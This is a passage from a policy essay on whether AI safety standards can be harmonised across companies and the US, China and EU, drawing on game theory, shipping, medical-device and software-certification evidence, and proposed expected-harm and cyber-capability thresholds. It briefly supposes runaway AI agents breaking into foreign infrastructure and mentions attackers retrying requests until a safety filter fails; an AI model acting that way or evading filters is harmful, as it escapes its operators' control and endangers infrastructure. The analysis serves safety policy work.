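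Many people inside the industry also disagree with Zuckerberg. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They describe "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone, and ask the American government to support international work on tools for pacing AI research. Dave Karpf, a critic of Amodei's plan, also accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he calls the present race a recipe for the worst outcomes but does not want the industry to police itself.

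Boeing had plenty of reason to build safe aircraft, but Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* attributes the 737 Max disaster to pressure to catch up with Airbus, which led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations. The case is also a difficult one for supporters of common standards, because aviation had them and they did not prevent the crashes.

### Different rules with results that others can use

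A view between these positions is that rules may differ as long as others can translate or recognise the results. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom provided much of the theory behind it. She studied polycentric governance, in which several partly independent authorities make rules for the same broad problem. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, she recalled a 1970s comparison of American police forces in which researchers found no large, centralised department that outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods across several measures.

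Ostrom thought that some collections of separate rules would fail. In a 2009 paper on climate change for the World Bank, she listed inconsistent policies, inadequate certification and free-riding among the problems of polycentric systems. Her studies of shared fisheries and irrigation also found that durable arrangements usually let the people affected by the rules help to change them. The AI frameworks lack this feature, since the companies write them and the public bears much of the risk.

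Robert Keohane and David Victor argued in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011) that a regime complex, a loosely linked set of institutions with none in charge, could adapt better than one comprehensive treaty when states' interests differed and the future was uncertain. They added that it would still have to be reasonably coherent and hold its members accountable. By that test, the AI frameworks are closer to fragmentation, because their thresholds and labels do not match.

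Aviation is a working example of recognition, since the American and European authorities normally accept much of each other's certification work under a bilateral agreement. After the 737 Max crashes, the European authority did its own review and let the aircraft return to service in January 2021, about two months after the American authority. Each could rely on the other in ordinary cases and still check the other's work when it lost confidence in it.

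AI evaluators could start similarly, by publishing their methods and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and by accepting another body's findings only after checking some of them. This would need less agreement than setting a single threshold and would leave room for better methods. But if every framework were recognised, a company could choose the weakest and still claim to have met an accepted standard. The parties would therefore have to agree on some minimum before recognising one another's rules.

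## The case that rival powers will keep standards apart

On a third view, the United States, China and the European Union will not agree even on a minimum standard for frontier AI. People who expect this may still strongly want a common standard. In theoretical support of this view, political scientists have observed that states can all want a common standard and still fail to agree on one, because each wants its own to be chosen.

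### A fight over whose standard

Suppose two powers, A and B, each have their own way of testing AI models. The scores below are invented, and A's comes first.

| | B uses A's standard | B uses B's standard |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's standard** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses B's standard** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both powers would rather share either standard than have none in common. If they agree on A's, B scores 2 and would drop to 0 by going back to its own, so it has no reason to break the agreement. This differs from the prisoners' dilemma between AI companies, where each gains by breaking the agreement. Each power still scores a point more when the shared standard is its own, perhaps because its testers already know the method and its companies need not change anything. Each therefore has a reason to hold out for its own standard, and if both do, both score 0.

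The power that commits first has the advantage. If one power writes its standard into law and its companies build their testing around it, its rival can see that it will not change course, and does best to adopt the same standard.

The American political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that his colleagues had concentrated on how states escape outcomes that are bad for everyone, when the harder question was often which of several good outcomes they would choose. He thought power decided that choice. A strong state can determine who takes part in the negotiation or who moves first, and it can use threats and rewards to change how much other states gain from each outcome.

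Krasner took his cases from communications. Radio signals interfere with one another, so even a weak state could spoil its neighbours' broadcasts, which gave it some influence over who used which frequencies. But the United States could photograph other countries by satellite without their cooperation, and those that objected could not stop it.

AI safety resembles the satellites more than the radio signals. An American company can sell its model to Americans whatever tests a Chinese laboratory uses, so the table's scores of zero for separate standards are probably too low. Suppose each power instead scores 2.2 when both keep their own standards. B then prefers keeping its own standard to adopting A's, which would give it only 2, and A feels the same about B's. The two powers keep separate standards, although their combined score is 4.4 and a shared standard would raise it to 5.

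A could still pay B to switch. A would gain 0.8 from the switch and B would lose 0.2, so any payment between those amounts would leave both better off. If separate standards were worth more than 2.5 to each, no such payment would exist. The theory therefore predicts that rivals will stay apart only when separate standards are valuable enough to them and nobody compensates the side that would lose by switching.

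Access to advanced chips is the obvious incentive to offer countries for adopting shared standards. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that an international agency certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and that countries without a certificate be barred from importing the best chips. He pointed out that many of the steps in making these chips can each be done by only one to three companies in the world.

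The United States has so far used chip controls mainly to protect its lead. It tightened them again on 16 November 2026, two days before a summit in Shenzhen at which Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, were to discuss AI safety. After the summit, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was ordering few of the best chips it may still buy because it was trying to make its own (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, access to American chips will remain a valuable bargaining tool for some time, but it will become less valuable as Chinese manufacturers catch up.

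### Influence inside the committees

Mattli and Büthe (2003) argue in *Setting International Standards* that success in the committees that write international standards depends less on a country's economic power than on how well its own standards system fits the international one. European countries mostly have a single national institute, which joins ISO and IEC directly and passes information between them and local companies. In the United States, hundreds of private organisations write standards, often in competition, and a coordinating body represents them abroad. An American company may therefore hear of an international draft late, when it is hard to change, and then find that other Americans want something different.

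In their later book, *The New Global Rulers*, Büthe and Mattli conclude that influence comes from providing timely information and speaking with one voice. In a summary of the argument for The Regulatory Review, they describe private international rulemaking as a political process "conducted in technical language".

China's centralised system should do well by this measure. The American system looks weak, though people told Roberts and Ziosi that large American technology companies can partly compensate by placing experts on several countries' committees. Mattli and Büthe's theory is better at explaining who shapes a standard than whether a great power will follow it. If American developers still lost the argument at ISO, their government would have little reason to adopt the result.

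### Four possible outcomes

In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that global rules work if the great powers agree and fail if they do not, whatever international organisations or campaigners do. The kind of success or failure, he thought, depends on the other states. He defined a great power in regulation as a government with a large internal market, because foreign companies will accept its rules to keep selling there. He counted two, the United States and the European Union.

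| | The great powers agree | The great powers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Other states' interests are close to a great power's** | Harmonised standards | Rival standards |
| **Other states' interests are far from the great powers'** | Club standards | Sham standards |

Under club standards, the great powers write the rules with like-minded countries and press the rest to comply. Under rival standards, each great power recruits allies for its own version. Sham standards are agreements that governments sign but nobody enforces.

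Any such count for AI must now include China, which has both a huge market and some of the strongest developers outside the United States. Market power may also work less well on AI than on cars or chemicals, because people in Europe can download an open-weight model even if its developer has no permission to sell there.

### Three powers and three approaches

The European Union has binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models, while the American government has chosen a voluntary approach. An executive order of June 2026 told agencies to design a scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and it ruled out compulsory licensing. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which he calls "super intelligence", though he added that "we have to watch it" (VOA's *US, China leaders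 agree on human control of military SI*). Bessent argues that America's best defence against dangerous Chinese models is to stay ahead of them.

China has been writing its own standards for frontier AI. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from a security policy centre in Geneva, describes two of the documents. One comes from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, and has a separate tier for the most advanced systems. The other is a framework by the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, which calls for testing models for extreme risks before release. According to the article, Chinese frameworks also require developers to report serious incidents quickly.

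These documents read much like their Western counterparts, but Chinese companies seem to do less in practice than the documents say. The Shanghai framework is not a law, and by Concordia's own count, half of the leading Chinese developers had recently published no safety test results.

### Where the powers already overlap

The GCSP article argues that the major powers worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that their operators cannot control. In May 2026, Bessent said Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

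There is even some agreement on which models deserve attention. A common measure is the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. South Korea uses about 10²⁶ as a reference point, and TC260's top tier starts near the same figure. Two members of Congress, one from each party, proposed a comparable threshold in a draft bill in June. The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ when it adopted its AI Act in 2024. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵, which is twice the EU figure and a fifth of the South Korean one.

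This counts as progress, because anyone can see that the European threshold is ten times lower. But the figure only determines which models a rule covers, so two countries could both adopt 10²⁶ and still demand completely different tests. Regulators use training compute because they can know it before training starts, whereas they often learn what a model can do only afterwards.

Parties that agree on a list of dangers can still set different standards for them, as AI companies have done with their thresholds for biological weapons. The GCSP article acknowledges that countries' legal instruments are often incompatible, even though it promotes a proposal for a global compact and so has reason to stress agreement.

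### Declarations and joint tests

Governments have tried several times to build on this overlap, but only the network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that evaluate models, has produced shared tests.

| Initiative | Which of the three powers take part | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | EU | Declaration |
| US–China channel and dialogue, September 2026 | United States and China | Agreement to talk, and an unwritten understanding on military AI |
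| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | None, though three EU members signed | Declaration promising a common framework |
| G20 compact, planned for 2027 | All three belong to the G20 | Proposal |
| Network of AI safety institutes, since 2024 | United States and EU | Joint tests with no pass mark |

The leaders of Finland and Norway launched the September call, and 22 leaders endorsed it, including the president of the European Commission. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the leaders want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access, and they want governments to coordinate common standards. They also want UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, verify compliance and bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold. The call is not binding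 and specifies no thresholds.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing from the call when it appeared, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration seven weeks later, so their absence in September did not mean they opposed cooperation in general.

The Paris text is more specific. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make them much easier to compare. However, the declaration contains no test, threshold or deadline. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among them,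 but Google, Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer are not.

The declaration's text was still changing as governments joined. An early version, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The version that the Dutch government published the next day adds verification. Verification would separate the declaration from one of Drezner's sham standards, but the signatories have yet to organise any.

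The prediction that rival powers will keep standards apart depends most on the United States and China. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue. Beijing called it the China–US AI Dialogue, but the White House said that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of AI.

The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for instance if an American company's runaway AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure and Beijing mistook the breach for a deliberate attack. Its value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers the call, questions an investor raised in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

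Before the November summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If that led to a shared test, it would be strong evidence against the prediction. The main result he reported afterwards was an understanding that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. That understanding did not appear in any of the written statements after the talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

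The institute network has done more practical work. Belfield lists its 2024 members as the EU's AI Office and ten countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore. China was not a member, although it had committed to founding an institute. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested one of Meta's Llama models on its general knowledge, its tendency to make things up and its command of several languages. Later exercises covered AI agents. The institutes were comparing their methods, so no model could pass or fail. The Paris signatories want the network to help make results comparable across countries.

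The network could become the start of what Drezner calls a club, with the United States and Europe inside and China outside. That would partly contradict the prediction, since two of the three powers would share tests. But the club would do little about a dangerous Chinese model, and American support for shared tests could disappear if they began to look like regulation.

Britain wants all three powers to join the same talks. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, will chair the G20 in 2027 and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the summit on 27 and 28 November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles: people must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers must be open about risks, independent experts must be able to check their work, and the public must benefit. Burnham was responding to a letter in which Britain's AI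 Security Institute warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) thinks Britain can lead on this but needs the support of the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus, so either could block the compact or insist on weaker wording. The compact's four principles are general enough for almost any government to sign. But the institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and these will be harder to agree on. A useful standard has to specify which tests count, and each power will probably prefer the tests its own developers already use.

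## Whether divergence costs safety or only money

If the United States, China and Europe keep their own tests for AI models, a company that sells in all three will have to pass each set of tests. Divergent standards can make companies repeat work and can keep goods out of foreign markets. They might also cause accidents, which would be a much stronger reason to harmonise them. Economists have measured the effect on trade fairly well, but the evidence on accidents comes mostly from ships and medical devices, where the companies being checked could often choose who checked them.

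### Paying for a second standard

A chip maker that sells to carmakers and to factories may have to meet both ISO 26262 and IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 is derived. Semiconductor Engineering's *Are We Too Hard On Artificial Intelligence For Autonomous Driving?* reports that NXP, a large chip supplier, works to four standards. Besides those two, it follows IATF 16949, on quality management in the car supply chain, and Automotive SPICE, which assesses how well a supplier manages development projects. NXP also monitors at least five other documents, including ISO 21448 and UL 4600. Of the four standards it works to, only ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 overlap closely, so a chip maker would still need something like the other two even if the whole world had a single functional safety standard.

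Public figures on the cost of a second standard are scarce. In *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification*, Hilderman (2014), a consultant in the field, put the extra cost of certifying aircraft software under the previous edition, DO-178B, at 20 to 40%. His estimate is for one standard. The cost of adding another depends on how much of the evidence a company can reuse. Suppose compliance with the first standard costs €300,000 and the second requires a similar amount of evidence. The second costs another €300,000 if none of the existing evidence is usable, but about €60,000 if four-fifths of it is.

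The German research project VirtuOS found that almost all the documents and test results produced for DO-178 could be reused under ISO 26262, according to eeNews Europe's *DO-178 software reuse in the ISO 26262 domain reduces cost*. That would put the cost nearer the lower figure, at least for aviation software that moves into cars, though moving car software into aircraft could well be harder.

The EU has funded larger attempts to make evidence reusable. One was OPENCOSS, whose partners included the train maker Alstom, Thales Avionics and Fiat's research centre. OPENCOSS's *Project Overview* lists four problems: the high initial cost of certification, the high cost of recertifying a product after a change, the difficulty of reusing certified components, and the difficulty of sharing components and expertise between industries. Only the last clearly results from having different standards.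 Recertification can be expensive under any standard. A change to a system can force engineers to rebuild the whole body of evidence, according to the EU's record of the project, CORDIS's *Open Platform for EvolutioNary Certification Of Safety-critical Systems*.

Simula's *OPENCOSS* lists the project's goals as a potential 40% cut in recurring certification costs across systems and 30% across industries. A successor, AMASS, ran from April 2016 to March 2019 with a budget of €20.5 million, according to UC3M's *AMASS*. It aimed to halve assurance work and cut recertification costs by 40%. De la Vara, Parra and colleagues' *AMASS* reports that 11 industrial case studies demonstrated the benefits, though the results varied with the starting point and the features each company used. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3* adds that the project quantified its results, but neither summary gives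 the measured savings. The percentages are therefore targets and don't measure the cost of having several standards.

Duplication also makes supply chains less flexible. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some industries ran short of critical components, and a factory could not simply substitute a car part because cars and factory equipment are certified to different standards. An IEC group has since been working on a technical report on how to treat hardware and software developed to ISO 26262 under IEC 61508, an approach close to mutual recognition.

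### The effect on trade

Schmidt and Steingress (2022), in *No double standards*, estimated how much trade grows when countries adopt the same voluntary standard. They counted a standard as harmonised when a national standards body accredited it and another country had also released it. They matched a database of more than a million standards, almost half of them harmonised, to trade in particular products between 20 industrialised countries and several large emerging economies from 1995 to 2014.

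They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in a similar group. Suppose France and Japan adopt the same standard for ladders but not for kettles. Trade in ladders then grows by 5% and trade in kettles by 4.4%. If trade in both had grown at the same rate before, the method attributes the extra 0.6 percentage points to the standard.

The actual average effect was 0.59%. That is small for any one product, but every year countries released harmonised standards affecting more than 40% of the trade flows in the data. Schmidt and Steingress estimate that harmonisation added 0.30 percentage points a year to world trade growth, or up to 13% of the total. Tariff cuts contributed a fifth as much over the same period.

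Schmidt and Steingress provide fairly credible evidence that harmonising standards increases trade. Committees might choose to harmonise standards for goods whose trade is already growing, but Schmidt and Steingress found no significant difference in earlier trends between products with and without harmonised standards. They also used adoption by neighbouring countries to predict when a country would adopt a standard, because a neighbour's decision is less likely to reflect that country's own trade, and got similar results.

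The gains went to large companies. In French customs data, only exporters in the top quarter by size sold significantly more abroad, by about 1.1%, and the number of exporters did not rise significantly. Schmidt and Steingress attribute this to the upfront cost of adapting a product, which a large firm can spread over more sales. This partly supports critics who expect common AI rules to favour the leading companies, but it does not show that small exporters lost sales.

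The study covers all kinds of voluntary standards, including those for screw threads and mobile phones, where much of the benefit comes from making products work together. The 0.59% cannot be applied to AI, because an AI company has no factory to retool for each country. However, the effect was larger for standards that signal quality or help buyers judge a product, and a safety certificate does both. These results do not measure whether the products became safer.

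### Ships and the societies that approve them

A classification society is a private organisation that writes rules for the structure and machinery of ships and sends surveyors to check that ships comply. Insurers rely on its certificate, and many governments delegate to it the legally required inspections of ships under their flag. The shipowner chooses and pays the society, so a society that insists on expensive repairs may lose the ship to a competitor. Until 2006, the main societies also each had their own rules on hull strength, so a shipyard could save money on steel by choosing the society with the least strict rules.

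The Erika, a 24-year-old tanker registered in Malta, broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled roughly 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Its structure had badly corroded. In 1998 the ship had moved from the French classification society Bureau Veritas to the Italian society RINA, which carried out a major survey that year and certified it. French courts later convicted RINA and Total, the oil company that had chartered the ship, over the pollution. Port inspectors and oil companies had also examined the Erika in its last years without stopping it from sailing.

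In November 2002, the Prestige, a 26-year-old tanker registered in the Bahamas, suffered hull damage in a storm off Galicia. Spain refused to let it shelter in port and ordered it out to sea, where it broke up six days later. It spilled about 63,000 tonnes of oil. Spain sued the ship's classification society, the American Bureau of Shipping, but an appeals court in New York ruled in 2012 that Spain had not shown that the society had been reckless.

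The Erika had changed classification societies, which fits the theory that owners shop for a lenient assessor but does not prove that its owner did. The Prestige fits the theory less well because it had stayed with the same society since it was built. A society might still be lenient with an old client to keep its business, but that is harder to establish. Spain's decision to send the Prestige away from the coast also made the spill worse.

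The societies' association, IACS, responded by tightening its rules on changing society, so that owners could not escape overdue repairs by moving. Then, in April 2006, its members brought in common structural rules for new tankers and bulk carriers, which stopped them from competing for business by accepting thinner steel. Even these began as two sets, one for each type of ship, which different groups of societies had drafted and IACS merged in 2015.

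Since 2009, European law has also allowed the European Commission to fine the classification societies that EU governments rely on. It requires the societies to set up an independent body to check the quality of their work, and to recognise one another's certificates for some equipment.

Port inspectors provide another check because they can detain an unsafe ship until its owner repairs it. The Paris Memorandum, an agreement among mostly European port authorities, compares flags by their detentions over three years. It starts from an expected detention rate of 7% and allows for chance, so a flag with 100 inspections goes on the black list if it has 12 or more detentions and on the white list if it has two or fewer. Malta was on the black list in the early 2000s and later moved to the white list. The Memorandum also ranks the societies, and IACS members generally do better than outsiders.

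Substandard ships are clearly concentrated under some flags. This may be because those flag states inspect poorly, because careless owners seek them out, or both. Choosing a lenient flag is itself a form of regulatory shopping, but we cannot tell from a list of detentions how much of the problem is due to careless owners and how much to poor inspection by the flag state.

It is also hard to credit the common structural rules with making ships safer. The share of inspections in the Paris area that led to a detention fell from about 9.5% in 2000 to under 5% in 2005, the year before the rules took effect. The rules applied only to new ships, while the Erika and the Prestige were old ones in poor condition. Large oil spills from tankers had already fallen from an average of almost 25 a year in the 1970s to about eight in the 1990s, and they fell further to two a year in the 2010s. Governments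 had meanwhile required double hulls and sped up the retirement of single-hulled tankers. The tighter rules on changing classification society and the stricter inspections are at least aimed at the failures that the Erika revealed.

### Medical devices approved in Europe or America first

Data on medical devices allow a comparison of two regulatory systems that covered many of the same products. Van Norman (2016) explains in *Drugs and Devices* that the United States relies on a single agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the EU, the maker of a higher-risk device hires a private company, called a notified body, to certify it. The *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes an e-mail in which one such body described itself as "a client working on behalf of the manufacturer". The EU's requirements were also easier to meet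 at the time. A device had to perform as intended and be likely to be safe, and only some high-risk devices needed clinical tests.

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices approved in the EU between 2005 and 2010. They searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

| | Approved first in the EU | Approved first in the US |
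|---|---|---|
| Devices | 232 | 77 |
| Devices with a safety alert or recall | 62 | 11 |
| Share | 27% | 14% |

The two groups may have differed in other ways, so Hwang and colleagues adjusted for time, type of treatment, regulatory route and company size. After adjustment, the rate of alerts and recalls was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in the EU. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 6.2, so the data fit anything from a moderate difference to a very large one.

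Some differences are hard to adjust for. Of the 232 devices in the first group, 103 had no American approval, and companies may have taken their riskier products to Europe because approval was easier there. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) reports that only seven of 27 newly certified European devices also had American approval. Alert counts also do not measure injuries directly, and a regulator that watches devices more closely will issue more alerts.

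Poor European records could mean the true gap was larger. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, describes a British study that asked manufacturers about 192 withdrawn or recalled devices. Only four supplied the requested data, which included the name of the body that approved the device.

The American system was stricter for some devices than for others. According to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, 40% of the devices approved in both Europe and the United States took an American route called 510(k), which mainly requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Their median delay after European approval was one month, compared with 36.3 months for devices that needed a new approval by the strictest route. Hwang told TCTMD that European doctors often wait for the results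 of American trials before they use a device widely. Patients in Europe may therefore have benefited from America's stricter system.

RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* reports a study that found no major consistent association between serious recalls of high-risk devices and either the clinical evidence available before approval or the devices' regulatory characteristics. The result casts doubt on how well any check before release can predict later problems. It does not directly contradict Hwang and colleagues, who compared devices by where they were approved first.

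Europe's weaker requirements and manufacturers' ability to choose their assessor could each explain the higher rate of alerts, and the study cannot separate their effects. The existence of two systems is a much less likely explanation. If both regions had adopted the European rules of the time, the duplication would have disappeared, but American patients would probably have been exposed to more faulty devices. A regulation that began to apply in 2021 has since tightened the EU's requirements for clinical evidence and its supervision of notified bodies.

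### Whether software safety standards work at all

Comparing one software safety standard with several assumes that such standards reduce accidents. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, found "little compelling evidence" that they do. The two NASA researchers had organised a workshop in 2014 on how to test standards such as DO-178C, ISO 26262 and IEC 61508. They argue that certifying software to a standard of unknown value is an experiment on the public, and that nobody is collecting the data needed to learn from it.

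Graydon and Holloway are not convinced that standards are responsible for aviation's excellent safety record, though its supporters often make that claim. Careful companies might build safe software and also comply with standards, without the compliance making the software safe. Some workshop participants thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software if the standards disappeared.

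Serious failures are also too rare for a simple comparison of accident rates. Suppose software built to one standard causes one accident per 100 million flight hours and software built to another causes half as many. After 200 million hours with each, the expected totals would be two accidents and one. A difference that small could easily be chance, and both standards would probably have changed before there were enough flight hours to tell.

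The standards rarely define success in a way that researchers can test. The workshop produced four possible definitions. A standard could limit uncertainty about whether software is safe, help developers avoid particular mistakes, or make developers more competent, if only by keeping incompetent ones out. It could also give certifiers leverage, because they can insist on a safer design by threatening to refuse a certificate. If standards work through that leverage, the assessor's independence may matter more than the standard's text, because developers who can take their software to a more lenient assessor can ignore the threat.

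Graydon and Holloway describe several ways to get better evidence. Researchers could check whether software built to a higher integrity level contains fewer dangerous faults. They could also ask different assessors to interpret the same requirement, or test how many planted errors a prescribed type of review finds. Companies would have to share fault records they now keep confidential, perhaps through a trusted intermediary that removes company names.

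Nobody has measured how many accidents occur under one software standard or under several, so the claim that several cause more accidents is unsupported. This lack of evidence does not show that the standards fail, and it would be reckless to abandon them because of it.

### Lenient assessors or different rules

Differences alone can cause failures. In 1999, NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because one team's software produced figures in American units and another team's was written for metric ones. Two safety standards that use the same word for different grades could cause a similar mistake when a component moves between industries. Such mistakes are a good reason to share vocabulary, but none of the studies of ships, devices or software measures how often they happen.

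The evidence for harm from lenient assessors and weak requirements is stronger, though still far from conclusive. The tanker Erika changed classification society the year before it sank, poorly maintained ships are concentrated under certain flags, and medical devices approved through Europe's easier system had more safety alerts. In each case, the company under inspection could choose an easier check. The NXP and VirtuOS examples also involve different standards, but the documented burden in those cases is extra work.

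AI companies have less need to shop for a standard because they write their own frameworks, but they can still choose among evaluators and organisations that publish guidance. Roberts and Ziosi warn of "forum shopping", in which states and companies take an issue to whichever body suits them. Roberts and Ziosi suggest dividing the work more clearly, with formal standards bodies handling well-established problems and faster-moving partners writing the detailed technical specifications for new ones.

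A single standard would not solve the problem if each developer still hired its own assessor and could replace a strict one, since penalties deter only companies that expect to be caught. The shipping industry's rules on changing classification societies suggest a more direct remedy. A developer that changes assessors could be required to give the new one all the old one's findings and fix any outstanding problems before it receives a new approval.

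## Whether AI risk can be measured in common units

Even an assessor with no reason to be lenient needs a way to measure risk. Engineers have a common unit for hardware, dangerous failures per hour, although different industries' grades match only roughly. They have no practical way to measure very rare software failures, so each standards committee prescribed its own working methods. Researchers have proposed common measures for AI, including the harm a model would add to the world each year and how well it predicts text. The harm estimates depend heavily on guesswork, while text prediction is easy to measure but only loosely related to how dangerous a model is.

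### What testing can show about rare failures

Suppose testers want to show with 99% confidence that a flight-control program fails less than once in a billion hours. They need a failure-free run so long that a program with exactly that failure rate would have only a 1% chance of completing it. That program's chance of running for *t* billion hours without failure is e^(−t), which falls to 1% when *t* is about 4.6, so the test would take about 4.6 billion hours, or 525,000 years. With 1,000 computers running in parallel, it would still take more than five centuries, and the testers would have to start again whenever the programmers fixed a fault.

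Two papers from 1993 explain why it is hard to avoid the lengthy testing needed to show that software is safe. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered having several teams write the same program separately and combining the versions' outputs by majority vote. This helps only if the versions rarely fail together, and showing that would take about as much testing as showing that one program was safe. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini calculated that, without other evidence, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another 1,000.

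Testing works much better for less ambitious targets. About 4,600 successes in a row support a failure rate below one in 1,000 with 99% confidence. An AI company could apply the same calculation to a filter that blocks harmful requests, but the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. A filter that blocked all 4,600 test requests could still fail on its first day because attackers don't choose their requests at random. They keep trying until one gets through, and then they may publish it.

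### Expected harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to put the leading companies' thresholds on one scale. They want a common floor and a shared way to measure it. For deliberate misuse, they use expected harm, the average amount of harm per year. They calculate it for each kind of attack:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

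They make this calculation with and without the AI model, subtract the harm that would happen anyway, and add up the differences for all kinds of attack. They then multiply the total by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. This number is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and can be higher for open weights because users can remove the safeguards.

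The figures below are invented and cover one kind of attack, ransomware against small firms.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% |
| Harm per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $100 million | $192 million |

With public access, the model adds $92 million of harm a year. If the developer serves only vetted customers, and this cuts the multiplier to 0.1, the model adds $9.2 million. If the developer publishes the weights and the multiplier is 3, the model adds $276 million.

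A developer could meet a limit in these units with a weaker model or tighter access. Common units would also allow comparisons between OpenAI's capability thresholds and Google DeepMind's, which already refer to expected harm.

### A tentative floor for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion. They compare this with $1 billion, the damage from a single incident that counts as catastrophic under SB 53, California's frontier AI law. To bring the added cost below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level.

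These numbers are much less reliable than they look. Anterola and colleagues chose the attack volumes, success rates and release multipliers themselves, and call them illustrative. They also assume that AI gives defenders no help, yet almost three-quarters of the total comes from phishing and other low-skill attacks, against which they think defensive AI is most mature. If defenders cancelled out all the low-skill attacks, about $18 billion would remain. SB 53 is also a loose comparison, because its limit applies to one incident, while the total covers a year's worth of mostly small crimes.

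Their firmest conclusion is that fully public access would add more than $1 billion of harm. It holds even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, but it depends on their guesses about how much AI helps attackers. They are less sure about access for vetted customers, because nobody has published good figures on how often attackers get past identity checks or monitoring.

Their proposed floor uses a capability test instead of the dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its attempts. Of two models released in April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed two attempts out of ten, and Mythos Preview completed three out of ten in an early evaluation and six in a later one. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having High cyber capability, and Anthropic had no cyber threshold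 to apply to Mythos Preview. The proposed floor would have required both companies to strengthen their safeguards.

This test is useful because outsiders can run it, but ten attempts are too few. A model with a 25% chance of completing the attack on each attempt would fail all ten about 6% of the time. The result also depends on how much computation the testers allow, since models do better with more and show no sign of levelling off. The proposal therefore fixes the allowance at 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), though a well-funded attacker could use more.

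Anterola and colleagues would require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, to avoid relying on one lucky attempt. But they specify a Clopper–Pearson interval, and a single success always puts its lower end above zero, however many attempts are made. One success in ten, for example, gives a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 45%. To guard against luck, they would have to require more successes or a lower end well above zero.

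More capable models will presumably complete the simulation easily, so the proposal includes higher levels for finding new vulnerabilities and for breaking into well-defended systems. Anterola and colleagues suggest testing the ability to find vulnerabilities with 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws, on which the best success rate was about 20%. They consider these higher levels more relevant to current policy.

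### No defensible number for biological weapons

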